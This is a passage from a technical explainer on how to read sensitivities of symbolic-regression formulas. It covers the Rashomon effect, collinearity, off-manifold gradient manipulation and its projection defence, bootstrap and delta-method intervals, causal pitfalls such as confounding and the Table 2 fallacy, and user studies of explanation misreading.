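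Behmer and colleagues used two rules to choose a formula from the front. One takes the formula with the lowest error, and the other takes the simplest valid formula whose error is within 10 per cent of the lowest among valid formulas. The rules gave different formulas for 8 of the 11 physical parameters. For one parameter, the two formulas differed by a single node, but the longer one was quadratic in the parameter and the shorter one was roughly linear.

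Two formulas can give similar values but very different sensitivities. For example, if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/6 accounts for 94 per cent of the variance of x², but its slope is 1 everywhere, while the slope of x² rises from 0 to 2.

The most accurate formula on the Pareto front may not be the true one. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports a front for the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The accepted law has 15 nodes, but a formula with 3 nodes reached an R² of 0.97 and one with 35 nodes reached 0.9999. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) found that programs typically return formulas that are either larger and more accurate than the accepted law or smaller and less accurate. Both kinds of formula can have different derivatives from the accepted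 law.

### How noise changes the slopes

*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) prints formulas fitted to simulated data from Coulomb's law, F = q1 q2/(4π ε r²). The law gives the force between charges q1 and q2 a distance r apart in a material with permittivity ε. The table gives the derivatives of the printed formulas where all four inputs equal 1.

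| Noise | Formula | Test error | Sensitivity to q1 | Sensitivity to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | True law | – | 0.080 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0.080 q1 q2/(ε r²) | 0.000006 | 0.080 | −0.160 |
| 0.15 | 0.084 q1 q2/(ε r²) | 0.144 | 0.084 | −0.168 |
| 0.20 | −0.045 + 0.110/r + 0.085 q1 q2/(ε r²) | 0.198 | 0.085 | −0.280 |
| 0.25 | −0.067 + 0.180/r + 0.082 q1 q2/(ε r²) | 0.236 | 0.082 | −0.344 |
| 0.25 | −0.064 + 0.180/r + 0.130 q2/(ε r) − 0.033 sin(q1) | 0.240 | −0.018 | −0.310 |

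The last two formulas have nearly the same test error, but the force at this point rises with q1 in one and falls in the other. Both also roughly double the sensitivity to distance. Without noise, all ten top-ranked formulas were the law itself.

HierBOSSS, the method that produced these formulas, may be less reliable than its paper suggests. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, found that the HierBOSSS code did not match the reported experiments. After they corrected the code, the method failed to recover the true formulas. The slopes in the table depend only on the printed formulas, so they are correct either way.

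The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise and notes that it may be weaker in problems without noise.

### When two features move together

Noise does the most damage to sensitivities when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Suppose x2 is always 0.01 above or below x1 in the data. These three formulas then never differ by more than 0.04:

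| Formula | Sensitivity to x1 | Sensitivity to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 x1 − 3 x2 | 5 | −3 | 2 |

Suppose there are 100 cases, the noise and x1 each have a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the features has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to x1. In a linear regression, the standard error of the coefficient on x2 is about 1/(√100 × 0.01) = 10, so the data cannot distinguish between coefficients of 0, 1 and −3. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 1/(√100 × 1) = 0.1, so the data give a much more precise estimate of the effect of both features rising together.

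*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites evidence that explanations become more consistent with more training data. Here, though, reducing the standard error from 10 to 0.1 would take a million similar cases, or a hundred cases in which x1 and x2 differed by about 1.

The front does not show this problem. The formulas 2 x1 and x1 + x2 have three nodes each, so the program keeps only the one that happens to fit slightly better. If it keeps 2 x1, the sensitivity to x2 is exactly zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the data rule out an effect of x2.

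### Slopes off the data surface

In the collinear example, all the data lie close to the line x1 = x2. We can add any multiple of x2 − x1 to a formula and barely change its predictions there, yet change its gradient as much as we like. The same is true of data near any curved surface, because we can add a function that is zero on the surface but changes steeply as we move off it. The predictions on the surface therefore determine only the slopes along it.

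Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data surface and almost any gradient a dishonest model builder wants. If the surface has d dimensions and there are D features, the mean squared difference from the desired gradient is at most d/D, after rescaling. For images, D is the number of pixels and d is thought to be far smaller, so the builder controls nearly the whole explanation. The builder has less freedom when there are only a few features.

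Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds taxes as a feature, and taxes are always 0.4 times income. It can then add to the score the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes), which is zero for every applicant.

| Feature | Original gradient | Manipulated gradient | Either gradient after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
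| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.086 |
| Taxes | 0 | −1,000 | 0.034 |

Every decision stays the same, but the manipulated gradient makes gender look irrelevant next to the financial features.

Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose explanations showed the number 42, whatever the image. The mean squared change in the outputs was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

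They propose projecting the gradient onto the data surface, which removes the part that points off it. The last column of the table shows that this undoes the bank's manipulation. For images, the projected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even for someone who trained a model specifically to do so. Estimating the surface can take a lot of computation. For one image dataset, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

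Projection doesn't reveal the separate effects of collinear features. It turns all three gradients in the collinear example into (1, 1), which only splits the total of 2 evenly. The split also changes with the units. If we record x2 in units a tenth of the size, the projected sensitivities become 0.02 for x1 and 1.98 per original unit of x2. The total is still 2, so it is safest to report that the output rises by 2 when both features rise by 1 in their original units. Finding out whether anyone can change the features separately requires knowledge of the real system.

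A printed formula makes the bank's trick easier to detect, because a reader who knows the tax rule can replace taxes with 0.4 × income and see that the added terms cancel.

*Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a program could search for simple surrogate rules that imitate an unfair black box but look fairer than it is. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines how closely such a surrogate can match the black box while hiding its unfairness. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found decision policies with verifiably identical behaviour but different feature attributions, and these policies behaved differently once the conditions changed. Slopes off the surface may therefore have no effect on current predictions but still matter when new cases leave the surface.

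### The standard error of a sensitivity

Even if we knew the right structure, we would have to estimate its constants from noisy data. The delta method converts uncertainty about the constants into uncertainty about a quantity computed from them. Reuter and de Franca give it for predictions, and it works in the same way for a sensitivity S:

variance of S ≈ Σi Σj (∂S/∂θi) (∂S/∂θj) Cov(θi, θj)

The θi are the fitted constants, and the covariance of a constant with itself is its squared standard error.

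In the running example, f = a ln(x1) + b x1 x2, with estimates a = 10 and b = 0.5. The sensitivity to x1 is a/x1 + b x2, which changes by 1/x1 per unit of a and by x2 per unit of b. At (4, 2) these rates are 0.25 and 2. If a and b have independent standard errors of 1 and 0.1, then

variance = (0.25 × 1)² + (2 × 0.1)² = 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.32. The sensitivity of 3.5 therefore has an approximate 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 4.1. The sensitivity to x2, which is b x1, equals 2, with a standard error of 0.4.

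Estimates of constants are often correlated, because raising one can make up for lowering another. The standard error of the sensitivity to x1 falls to 0.15 if a and b have a correlation of −0.8 and rises to 0.43 if the correlation is 0.8. The analyst therefore needs the full covariance matrix, which most fitting software can return.

At (4, 2), f is more sensitive to x1 than to x2 by 1.5. Both sensitivities contain b, so the standard error of this difference should be calculated by applying the delta method to the difference itself. This gives 0.32 when a and b are independent, whereas treating the two sensitivities as independent would give 0.51.

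In this example the delta method is exact because the sensitivity is linear in the constants. When a constant is inside an exponential or a sine, the method is approximate, and the true interval may be lopsided. Reuter and de Franca describe a slower alternative, profile likelihood, which fixes one constant at a series of values, refits the others each time and records how much the fit worsens.

We can apply it to a sensitivity by rewriting the formula so that the sensitivity is one of its constants. At (4, 2), S = a/4 + 2b, so a = 4S − 8b and the formula becomes

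f = (4S − 8b) ln(x1) + b x1 x2

Profiling S then gives an interval for the sensitivity directly.

### Why the standard error is too small

The calculation assumes that someone chose the structure before seeing the data. In symbolic regression, the program may have tried millions of structures and kept one that happened to fit the noise in this sample. The remaining errors then look smaller than the real noise, which makes the standard errors too small. Reuter and de Franca make the related point that flexible symbolic models over- or underfit too easily to give an unbiased estimate of the noise.

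The extreme case is a feature that the formula omits. Its sensitivity is zero whatever the constants are, so the delta method gives it a standard error of zero. In the collinear example, the formula 2 x1 would give x2 a sensitivity of 0 ± 0, although the data are also compatible with sensitivities of −3 and 1.

To account for uncertainty about the formula's structure, we add the variance between formulas to the average variance within them. Suppose that, on repeated samples, the search would return a formula with a sensitivity of 3.5 and a standard error of 0.32 in 70 per cent of cases, and one with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.3 in the other 30 per cent. The average variance within formulas is about 0.10, and the variance between them is 0.7 × 0.3 × 1² = 0.21. The combined standard error is therefore 0.56, compared with 0.32 for the more common formula alone.

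### Bootstrapping the whole search

We can estimate this larger uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the data we have:

1. Draw as many rows as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the whole search on this sample, including the rule for choosing a formula from the front.
3. Differentiate the chosen formula at the point of interest and record the sensitivity, entering zero if the feature is absent.
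4. Repeat a few hundred times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Refitting only the constants of the original formula would skip the second step and miss the uncertainty about structure.

According to Reuter and de Franca, Manzi and Vasile used an early version in 2020, when they bootstrapped a symbolic regression of spacecraft dynamics. They grouped similar formulas and plotted the spread of the constants, but did not calculate intervals. Sensitivities are easier to compare than constants because any two differentiable formulas have a slope at the same point, even if they share no terms.

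A histogram of the slopes is worth showing along with the interval, because if half the searches give a slope of 0 and half give 2, the average of 1 matches neither group. The interval is only approximate, and running hundreds of searches can take a long time.

Repeating the search on the same data measures only the randomness of the search, which can be considerable. Behmer and colleagues ran PySR on several processor cores at once, and the same random seed did not always give the same result. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) used 25 independent runs and, among similarly good formulas, preferred those that recurred. But every run uses the same noisy data, so a formula can recur because it fits the noise.

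Many studies report how often a term recurs instead of how much its slope varies. *Learning effective Sargassum transport dynamics from limited drifter observations* (2026), a study of drifting seaweed, defines a term's frequency as the share of bootstrap fits that include it. How often terms recur can differ greatly between datasets. In *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025), no term appeared in more than 11 per cent of the fits to atmospheric data, while three terms appeared in every fit to sea-surface data and four others appeared in none.

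Even when the same terms appear in most runs, the slopes may vary between runs. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), the four most frequent terms on a pharmacology problem each appeared in 84 to 100 per cent of 25 runs, and all four belonged to the true equations. The runs still approximated one nonlinear growth curve in different ways, which can produce different slopes. The seaweed study also found that some stable terms barely improved predictions.

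A feature's low frequency across fits can also mislead. If x1 and x2 are interchangeable, each may appear in only half the fits, although every fit contains one of them. Removing just one would not reduce accuracy either, because the other could replace it. *SeqMaestro* deals with this by merging related features before evaluating them. In a study of where a gene-silencing mark returns to DNA, different models used different measures of the density of the sequence CG. The merged feature was stable across random subsamples and associated with the outcome, and removing it reduced accuracy.

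### Intervals from disagreement between formulas

Only 4 of the 18 papers in Reuter and de Franca's survey calculate intervals of any kind. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026), a more recent study, shows how much keeping several formulas can improve intervals. Cham, Tama and Wang tested prediction intervals on 109 problems. They began with conformal prediction, a standard technique that sets some data aside and makes the interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of the errors on that data, here 90 per cent.

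Within the range of the training data, the intervals contained about 90 per cent of outcomes, as intended. Cham and colleagues counted coverage of at least 88 per cent as meeting this target. Outside the training range, intervals around the single best formula from a program called LLM-SR met it on only 57 problems. Combining the 24 best formulas while keeping the interval width constant raised the number to 58. Combining them and widening the intervals wherever they disagreed raised it to 94.

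The weaker formulas had to be given more weight than standard statistical theory assigns. The standard weights fall so steeply with small losses of accuracy that the best formula received nearly all the weight. With 3,200 rows of data, for example, a formula whose squared error is 1 per cent lower than that of an equally complex rival gets about 10 million times the weight. Averaging with these weights would hide most of the disagreement between the formulas about slopes.

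These intervals apply to outputs, not slopes, because conformal prediction needs observed errors and a table of outcomes contains no observed slopes. If the formula is a surrogate for a black box, however, the analyst can get slopes from the black box and calibrate an interval on the formula's slope errors.

### Reporting the range of slopes

When a full bootstrap is impractical, an analyst can differentiate every near-best formula and report the lowest and highest slopes. For the two Coulomb formulas at a noise level of 0.25, the sensitivity to q1 runs from −0.018 to 0.082, so its sign is uncertain. The sensitivity to distance is consistently negative, running from −0.344 to −0.310, but both values are about twice the true one, so even a narrow range can exclude the true value.

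In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) studied a similar range for machine-learning models on 35 datasets. They kept every model whose error was within 5 per cent of the best and computed its partial dependence curve, which shows the average prediction at each value of a feature. For a smooth model, the slope of this curve is the average sensitivity at that value. They then averaged the curves and bootstrapped the models to put a band around the average.

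They report that the band covered less than 70 per cent of the best model's curve in most cases (15 of the 29 datasets with a band). Coverage tended to be lower when a larger share of the models was near-best, which they attribute to more diverse explanations.

Part of that pattern comes from how they built the band. It measures uncertainty about the average curve, so it tends to narrow as the number of models grows, even if the models disagree just as much. With only two models, the band stretches from one curve to the other and always contains the best one. On forest-fire data, 21 of the 22 models were near-best, and the band covered only 14 per cent of the best model's curve. Plotting the full range of slopes shows disagreement about a sensitivity better than plotting a band around their average.

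*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats agreement across all near-best models as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the phenomenon and not to one model. This overstates the evidence if the models share the same noisy data or the search favours one kind of formula. The range also covers only the formulas the search found. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists methods for finding or approximating the whole set of near-best models for decision trees, risk scores and some other model types. An exhaustive search can do the same for short formulas.

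The range also depends on which formulas the analyst allows. Adding the earlier ripple, 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − 4)), to the running example barely affects the fit but changes the sensitivity to x1 at (4, 2) to 13.5. The combined formula has a complexity of 19, so a limit of 20 nodes would not exclude it. Behmer and colleagues used a rule that would exclude it. When choosing the simpler formula, they rejected formulas with constants above 100 in absolute value. They also removed sines and cosines from the search after finding that formulas containing them had slopes that differed from the emulator's by more than ten times the acceptable amount.

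Anyone reporting a range should therefore state the error tolerance, the size limit, the functions allowed and the number of formulas compared. For the collinear example, the report could read: "Three linear formulas with at most seven nodes fit the data to within 0.04 of one another. Their sensitivities to x2 run from −3 to 1, but the output of each formula rises by 2 when x1 and x2 both rise by 1."

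## From a sensitivity of the model to the effect of an action

A causal reading of a sensitivity adds the claim that if someone changes the feature by one unit, the outcome itself changes by the stated amount. A formula fitted to observed cases only describes how the average outcome differs between cases with different values of the feature, and those cases may also differ in other ways.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates the difference with study hours and grades. Suppose each hour of study adds 2 points to a student's grade on average. A teacher can also fit a formula in the other direction, to estimate study hours from grades. If study hours have a standard deviation of 5 and everything else that affects the grade has a standard deviation of 10, the slope of this formula is 0.25 hours per point. Students whose grades are four points apart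 differ by an hour of study on average, but giving a student four extra points does not change how long that student studied.

Researchers write E[Y | x] for the average outcome among cases where a feature happens to equal x, and E[Y | do(x)] for the average outcome if someone set the feature to x. A fitted formula estimates E[Y | x], but deciding whether to change the feature requires E[Y | do(x)].

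### A formula that predicts well and gives bad advice

Suppose a hospital uses a drug that shortens stays, and doctors prescribe 2 mg for each point on a severity scale. The average stay in days is

stay = 2 + 3 × severity − 1 × dose

The hospital's records contain the dose and the stay, but not the severity. Because severity is always half the dose, a program fitted to these records finds

stay = 2 + 0.5 × dose

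| Severity (not recorded) | Dose (mg) | Average stay (days) | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The formula gives the correct average stay at every dose, but its slope has the wrong sign for the effect of changing the dose. If a doctor raises the dose from 8 to 9 mg for a patient with a severity of 4, the formula predicts a stay of 6.5 days, while the actual average would be 5 days.

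This is confounding: a common cause of the feature and the outcome distorts the slope. In this linear example, the fitted slope is the feature's own effect plus the effect of the omitted cause times the change in that cause per unit of the feature: −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. More records would not correct the slope, and the formula would still pass a test on new patients as long as the doctors kept to their rule.

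If the doctors always followed the rule, recording severity would still not be enough, because dose and severity would be perfectly collinear and we could not separate their effects using the data. Some equally ill patients must receive different doses, for reasons that do not affect the stay. The hospital could do this with an experiment that randomly assigns slightly higher or lower doses.

### The asthma case

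Aldeia and de França attribute the low risk of asthma patients in the pneumonia model to the patients' medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account and attributes the low risk to intensive care.

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthma patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

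The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model is a sum of curves for single features and surfaces for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it also associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

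Experts can delete the asthma term from such a model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Both changes rely on medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, and its predictions do not change that care.

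### When a slope estimates an effect

To decide whether a slope is causal, we need to know how the features influence one another. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the drug example, arrows go from severity to the dose and the stay, and from the dose to the stay.

A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the feature, as in dose ← severity → stay. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion sets two conditions on the other features in the formula:

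- None of them is a consequence of the feature we want to change.
- Together, they block every back-door path.

Including severity in the formula blocks the path above. However, if two arrows on a path point into the same feature, that feature is a collider. A collider already blocks the path, and including it in the formula opens the path.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the partial dependence curve, a model's average prediction at each value of a feature, has the same formula as Pearl's method for computing a causal effect from observational data. If the back-door criterion holds and the model gives the correct average outcome for every combination of features, the curve shows the average effect of setting the feature to each value. If the model's formula is also smooth, its average sensitivity at a given value is the average effect, per unit, of a small change from that value.

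They list three requirements: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw the diagram, and a tool such as the partial dependence curve. With a closed-form model, the derivative can serve as the tool, but then the model's slopes must be accurate as well as its predictions.

Zhao and Hastie's first application concerns air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. The curves from three models suggest that prices barely respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie do not claim that pollution causes the drop, because an unrecorded cause could also produce it. They recommend using such curves to suggest hypotheses for carefully designed studies to test.

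Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give conditions under which an analyst can identify the direct causes of an outcome without a full causal diagram. They study the average change in the model's prediction when a yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed. Under their assumptions, this change is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. Instead of the full diagram, the analyst only has to know that no feature is a consequence of the outcome. The other assumptions are demanding because the model must match the data's probabilities exactly and no relevant variable may be missing.

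Even then, effects with opposite signs can cancel in the average and hide a cause.

### Direct and total effects

A mediator is a feature through which another feature acts. In the running example, f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2, suppose f describes the outcome correctly and x2 responds to x1 according to x2 = 10 − 2 x1. At (4, 2), the direct effect of x1 is its sensitivity, 3.5 per unit, which holds x2 fixed. The total effect includes the response of x2:

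3.5 + 2 × (−2) = −0.5

Raising x1 therefore lowers the outcome, even though the sensitivity to x1 is positive. If x1 rises to 4.1, x2 falls to 1.8 and f falls from 17.86 to 17.80.

In the Boston data, Zhao and Hastie found that houses farther from employment centres tend to cost more. But with the other attributes held fixed, greater distance lowers the model's predicted price, mostly at very short distances. They suggest that city districts have disadvantages, such as more crime, that outweigh the convenience of living near work. Someone comparing two otherwise identical districts needs the direct effect of distance, which is the one with the other attributes held fixed.

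In *FADO* (2026), Flaxman, Carr and colleagues compare a feature's importance for prediction with the effect of changing it, using small causal structures:

| Role of the feature | Useful for prediction | Changing it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Cause that acts only through a recorded mediator | No | Yes |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome, but has no effect | No | No |
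| Consequence of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Common consequence of the outcome and another feature | Yes | No |

The case in the second row is easy to overlook. A perfectly accurate formula can omit a cause that affects the outcome only through a recorded mediator, because the mediator already contains the cause's information. The cause then has zero sensitivity, even though it may be the only feature anyone can change.

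FADO is a neural network that estimates these effects from a table of data without a diagram. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on artificial datasets with known effects, drawn from 11 families of causal structure. On new datasets from the same families, its estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 with the true effects, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for estimates based on each feature's correlation with the outcome. FADO's lowest correlation, 0.74, came from a family with hidden common causes.

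Different causal structures can produce identical data, and collecting more data then doesn't help distinguish them. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their method averages the effects over the structures that fit the data, weighting each structure by how common it was in training. An analyst who uses the method therefore assumes that the real system resembles the training structures.

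### Why one formula does not give every feature's effect

A gradient lists the sensitivities to all features side by side, which can lead readers to interpret them all in the same way. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes the same problem in medical research, where the second table of a paper often lists all the coefficients from one model.

Their example is a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the model includes them to block the back-door paths. If age also affects smoking, the three coefficients mean different things. The coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out the part of smoking's effect that passes through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out the parts of age's effect that pass through smoking and HIV.

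Some invented numbers show how large the differences can be. We treat every quantity as a numerical score, and each equation also has some chance variation:

- smoking = 0.5 × age
- HIV = 0.2 × smoking + 0.1 × age
- stroke = 3 × HIV + 2 × smoking + 1 × age

Smoking affects stroke by 2 directly and by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 through HIV, for a total of 2.6. Age affects it by 1 directly, by 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3 through smoking, and by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 through HIV alone, also for a total of 2.6.

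Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. In our example, suppose the chance variation in smoking is a trait u, such as stress, and each unit of u also adds 4 to the stroke score. Since u equals smoking − 0.5 × age, the added 4u equals 4 × smoking − 2 × age. The fitted formula's coefficient for smoking therefore rises by 4, and its coefficient for age falls by 2.

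| Feature | Coefficient without u | Coefficient with u | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Age | 1 | −1 | 2.6 |

The coefficient for HIV is still correct, but age now looks protective. Among people who smoke equally, the older ones have less of the trait, which lowers their stroke scores. Smoking is a collider between age and the trait, so including smoking distorts the coefficient for age, but leaving it out would confound the coefficient for HIV.

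Westreich and Greenland suggest using a different model for each total effect. A model with age alone gives the correct 2.6 for age, even though the trait is unrecorded. For smoking, the model should include age and leave out HIV, but in this example it would give 6.6 because it can't adjust for the trait. An analyst using symbolic regression would likewise have to rerun the search with different features instead of taking another derivative of the same formula.

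*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, argues that the coefficients of the adjustment features are not worth reporting. But Westreich and Greenland accept reporting them if researchers label them as direct effects and have measured the causes that would confound them.

Interactions raise the same issue. In the running example, the sensitivity to x1 rises with x2. If x2 is only correlated with an unrecorded cause, the effect of x1 may be stronger in cases where x2 is higher, but raising x2 would not strengthen it.

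### When the other features cannot stay fixed

A direct effect may describe an action that nobody can carry out. Westreich and Greenland point out that the direct effect of age on stroke requires people's smoking and HIV status to stay constant as they grow older.

The UCI page for the public dataset *Concrete Compressive Strength* lists each ingredient in kilograms per cubic metre of mixture, so added cement has to displace something else. The cement sensitivity of 0.132 in de Franca and Aldeia's formula describes adding cement while the other ingredients stay fixed, which is generally impossible.

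We can replace it with a directional derivative, which gives the rate of change when several features move together. If an action changes each feature xj by vj per unit of the action, the rate is

Σ vj · ∂f/∂xj

Suppose cement has a density of 3.15 kg per litre and sand, the fine aggregate, has a density of 2.65. A kilogram of cement takes up 0.317 litres, the volume of 0.841 kg of sand. Swapping one for the other in the 3-day-old example mix gives

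0.132 − 0.841 × (−0.0328) = 0.160

Strength is measured in megapascals (MPa), so the predicted gain is 0.160 MPa per kilogram of cement. The table compares this gain with those from other ways of adding the kilogram. It omits the slag term, whose coefficient is lost.

| Action | Predicted change in strength (MPa) |
|---|---|
| Add 1 kg of cement and hold everything else fixed | 0.132 |
| Add 1 kg of cement and remove 0.841 kg of sand | 0.160 |
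| Add 1 kg of cement to the batch, which dilutes everything slightly | 0.153 |
| Add 1 kg of cement and 1.011 kg of water, and remove 3.52 kg of sand | −0.049 |

The last action keeps the ratio of water to cement constant, which turns a predicted gain into a small loss because the formula's sensitivity to water is −0.293. For 10 kg of added cement, the exact changes are 1.56 MPa when only sand is reduced to make room and −0.50 MPa when water rises in proportion. A description of an action that adds cement therefore has to include how the other ingredients change.

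Both 10 kg changes stay within the ranges that SCI2S's *Concrete dataset* lists for each ingredient, such as 102 to 540 kg for cement. The combination could still be unlike any mix in the data.

The total effect in the running example is also a directional derivative, along the direction (1, −2). That direction comes from a causal relationship between the features, while the direction for concrete comes from volume and the choice of recipe. Choosing the right direction does not remove confounding in either case. If engineers tended to use more cement when their other materials were poor, the formula would understate the effect of cement in every row of the table.

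### How people read explanations

Several user studies suggest that people infer more from explanations than the explanations support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people with no machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When shown how much each feature contributed to one applicant's score, four inferred from the contributions which way to change a feature. One reasoned that features with negative contributions had low values and needed to increase.

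The participants also saw curves of the applicant's score as one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. The slope of such a curve is a sensitivity. All nine participants correctly read which way the score would move, but they treated the shape or steepness of the curves as a measure of importance and assumed the same slopes applied to other applicants. In a second study, with 316 participants, a chatbot helped people recognise unsupported conclusions. It told them what an explanation could not show, then offered a different explanation that answered their question.

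Those mistakes are about the model, whereas Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested for mistakes about the world in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Their participants advised a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary, which an AI system had predicted to be below £30,000. Some also saw explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

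In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who saw explanations recommended the changes more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. They did not rate the features as better predictors, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education and employment sector, which people already thought would affect salary.

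A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the result and also tested a warning. The warning said that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations do not show what causes higher salaries. With it, recommendations fell to about the same level as those of people who saw no explanation. A similar warning could accompany a reported sensitivity, although Tešić and Hahn tested statements about changed predictions rather than slopes.

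Explanations can mislead professionals too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists mistaken sentences from published applied papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the feature's attribution. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service used a model to judge the risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues argue that the conflict draws attention away from other relevant features and leads people to give that one too much causal weight.

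### Which decision needs which assumption

| Use | Question | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a formula | Does its output respond to this feature? | The derivative is correct |
| Auditing a black box through a surrogate | Does the black box respond to this feature? | Gradient fidelity |
| Forecasting, as an insurer does | What outcome should we expect for this case? | Accurate predictions, and no change in how the outcomes arise |
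| Advice on a model's decision | What would change the decision? | The formula matches the model in use, and the advice describes a feasible change |
| Choosing an intervention | What would change the outcome? | The causal conditions, accurate slopes, and a feasible change within the range of the data |

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses gender can compare its output for the two values of gender, with everything else fixed. The combination of features doesn't have to be common or even possible, and the comparison requires no claim about causes in the world. The auditor can't make this comparison directly if the feature is not one of the model's inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* warns that for image models, whose inputs are pixels, unmeasured common causes can confound explanations in terms of larger features.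 A lending formula without gender has no sensitivity to it, even if postcode or occupation partly stands in for gender. To measure that indirect influence, the auditor needs evidence about how the features are related.

Advice to a rejected applicant, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, must describe changes the applicant can actually make. Suppose a lender's score falls by 6 points for each £1,000 of debt and rises by 4 points for each £1,000 of savings, and an applicant is 12 points short. Going by the debt sensitivity alone, repaying £2,000 would be enough. But if the applicant repays the debt from savings, each £1,000 repaid adds only 6 − 4 = 2 points, so reaching the threshold takes £6,000. The advice can also fail if the lender changes the model before the applicant reapplies.

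*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) provides curves that show how a model's output changes when the other features respond to the action. Ordinary partial dependence plots leave out those responses.

The applicant only wants to change the lender's decision, so none of this requires debt to cause missed payments. The lender also cares whether the applicant will repay, which is a causal question. A model might well predict a higher salary for someone who rents a penthouse, one of the features in Tešić and Hahn's study, but signing the lease would not raise that person's pay.

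Lumadjeng and colleagues use the term "counterfactual reasoning" for ECSEL's exact rescaling of a score. The calculation describes how the score changes. It can support advice only if the rescaling also matches something a person can do, and a claim about the outcome requires causal evidence.

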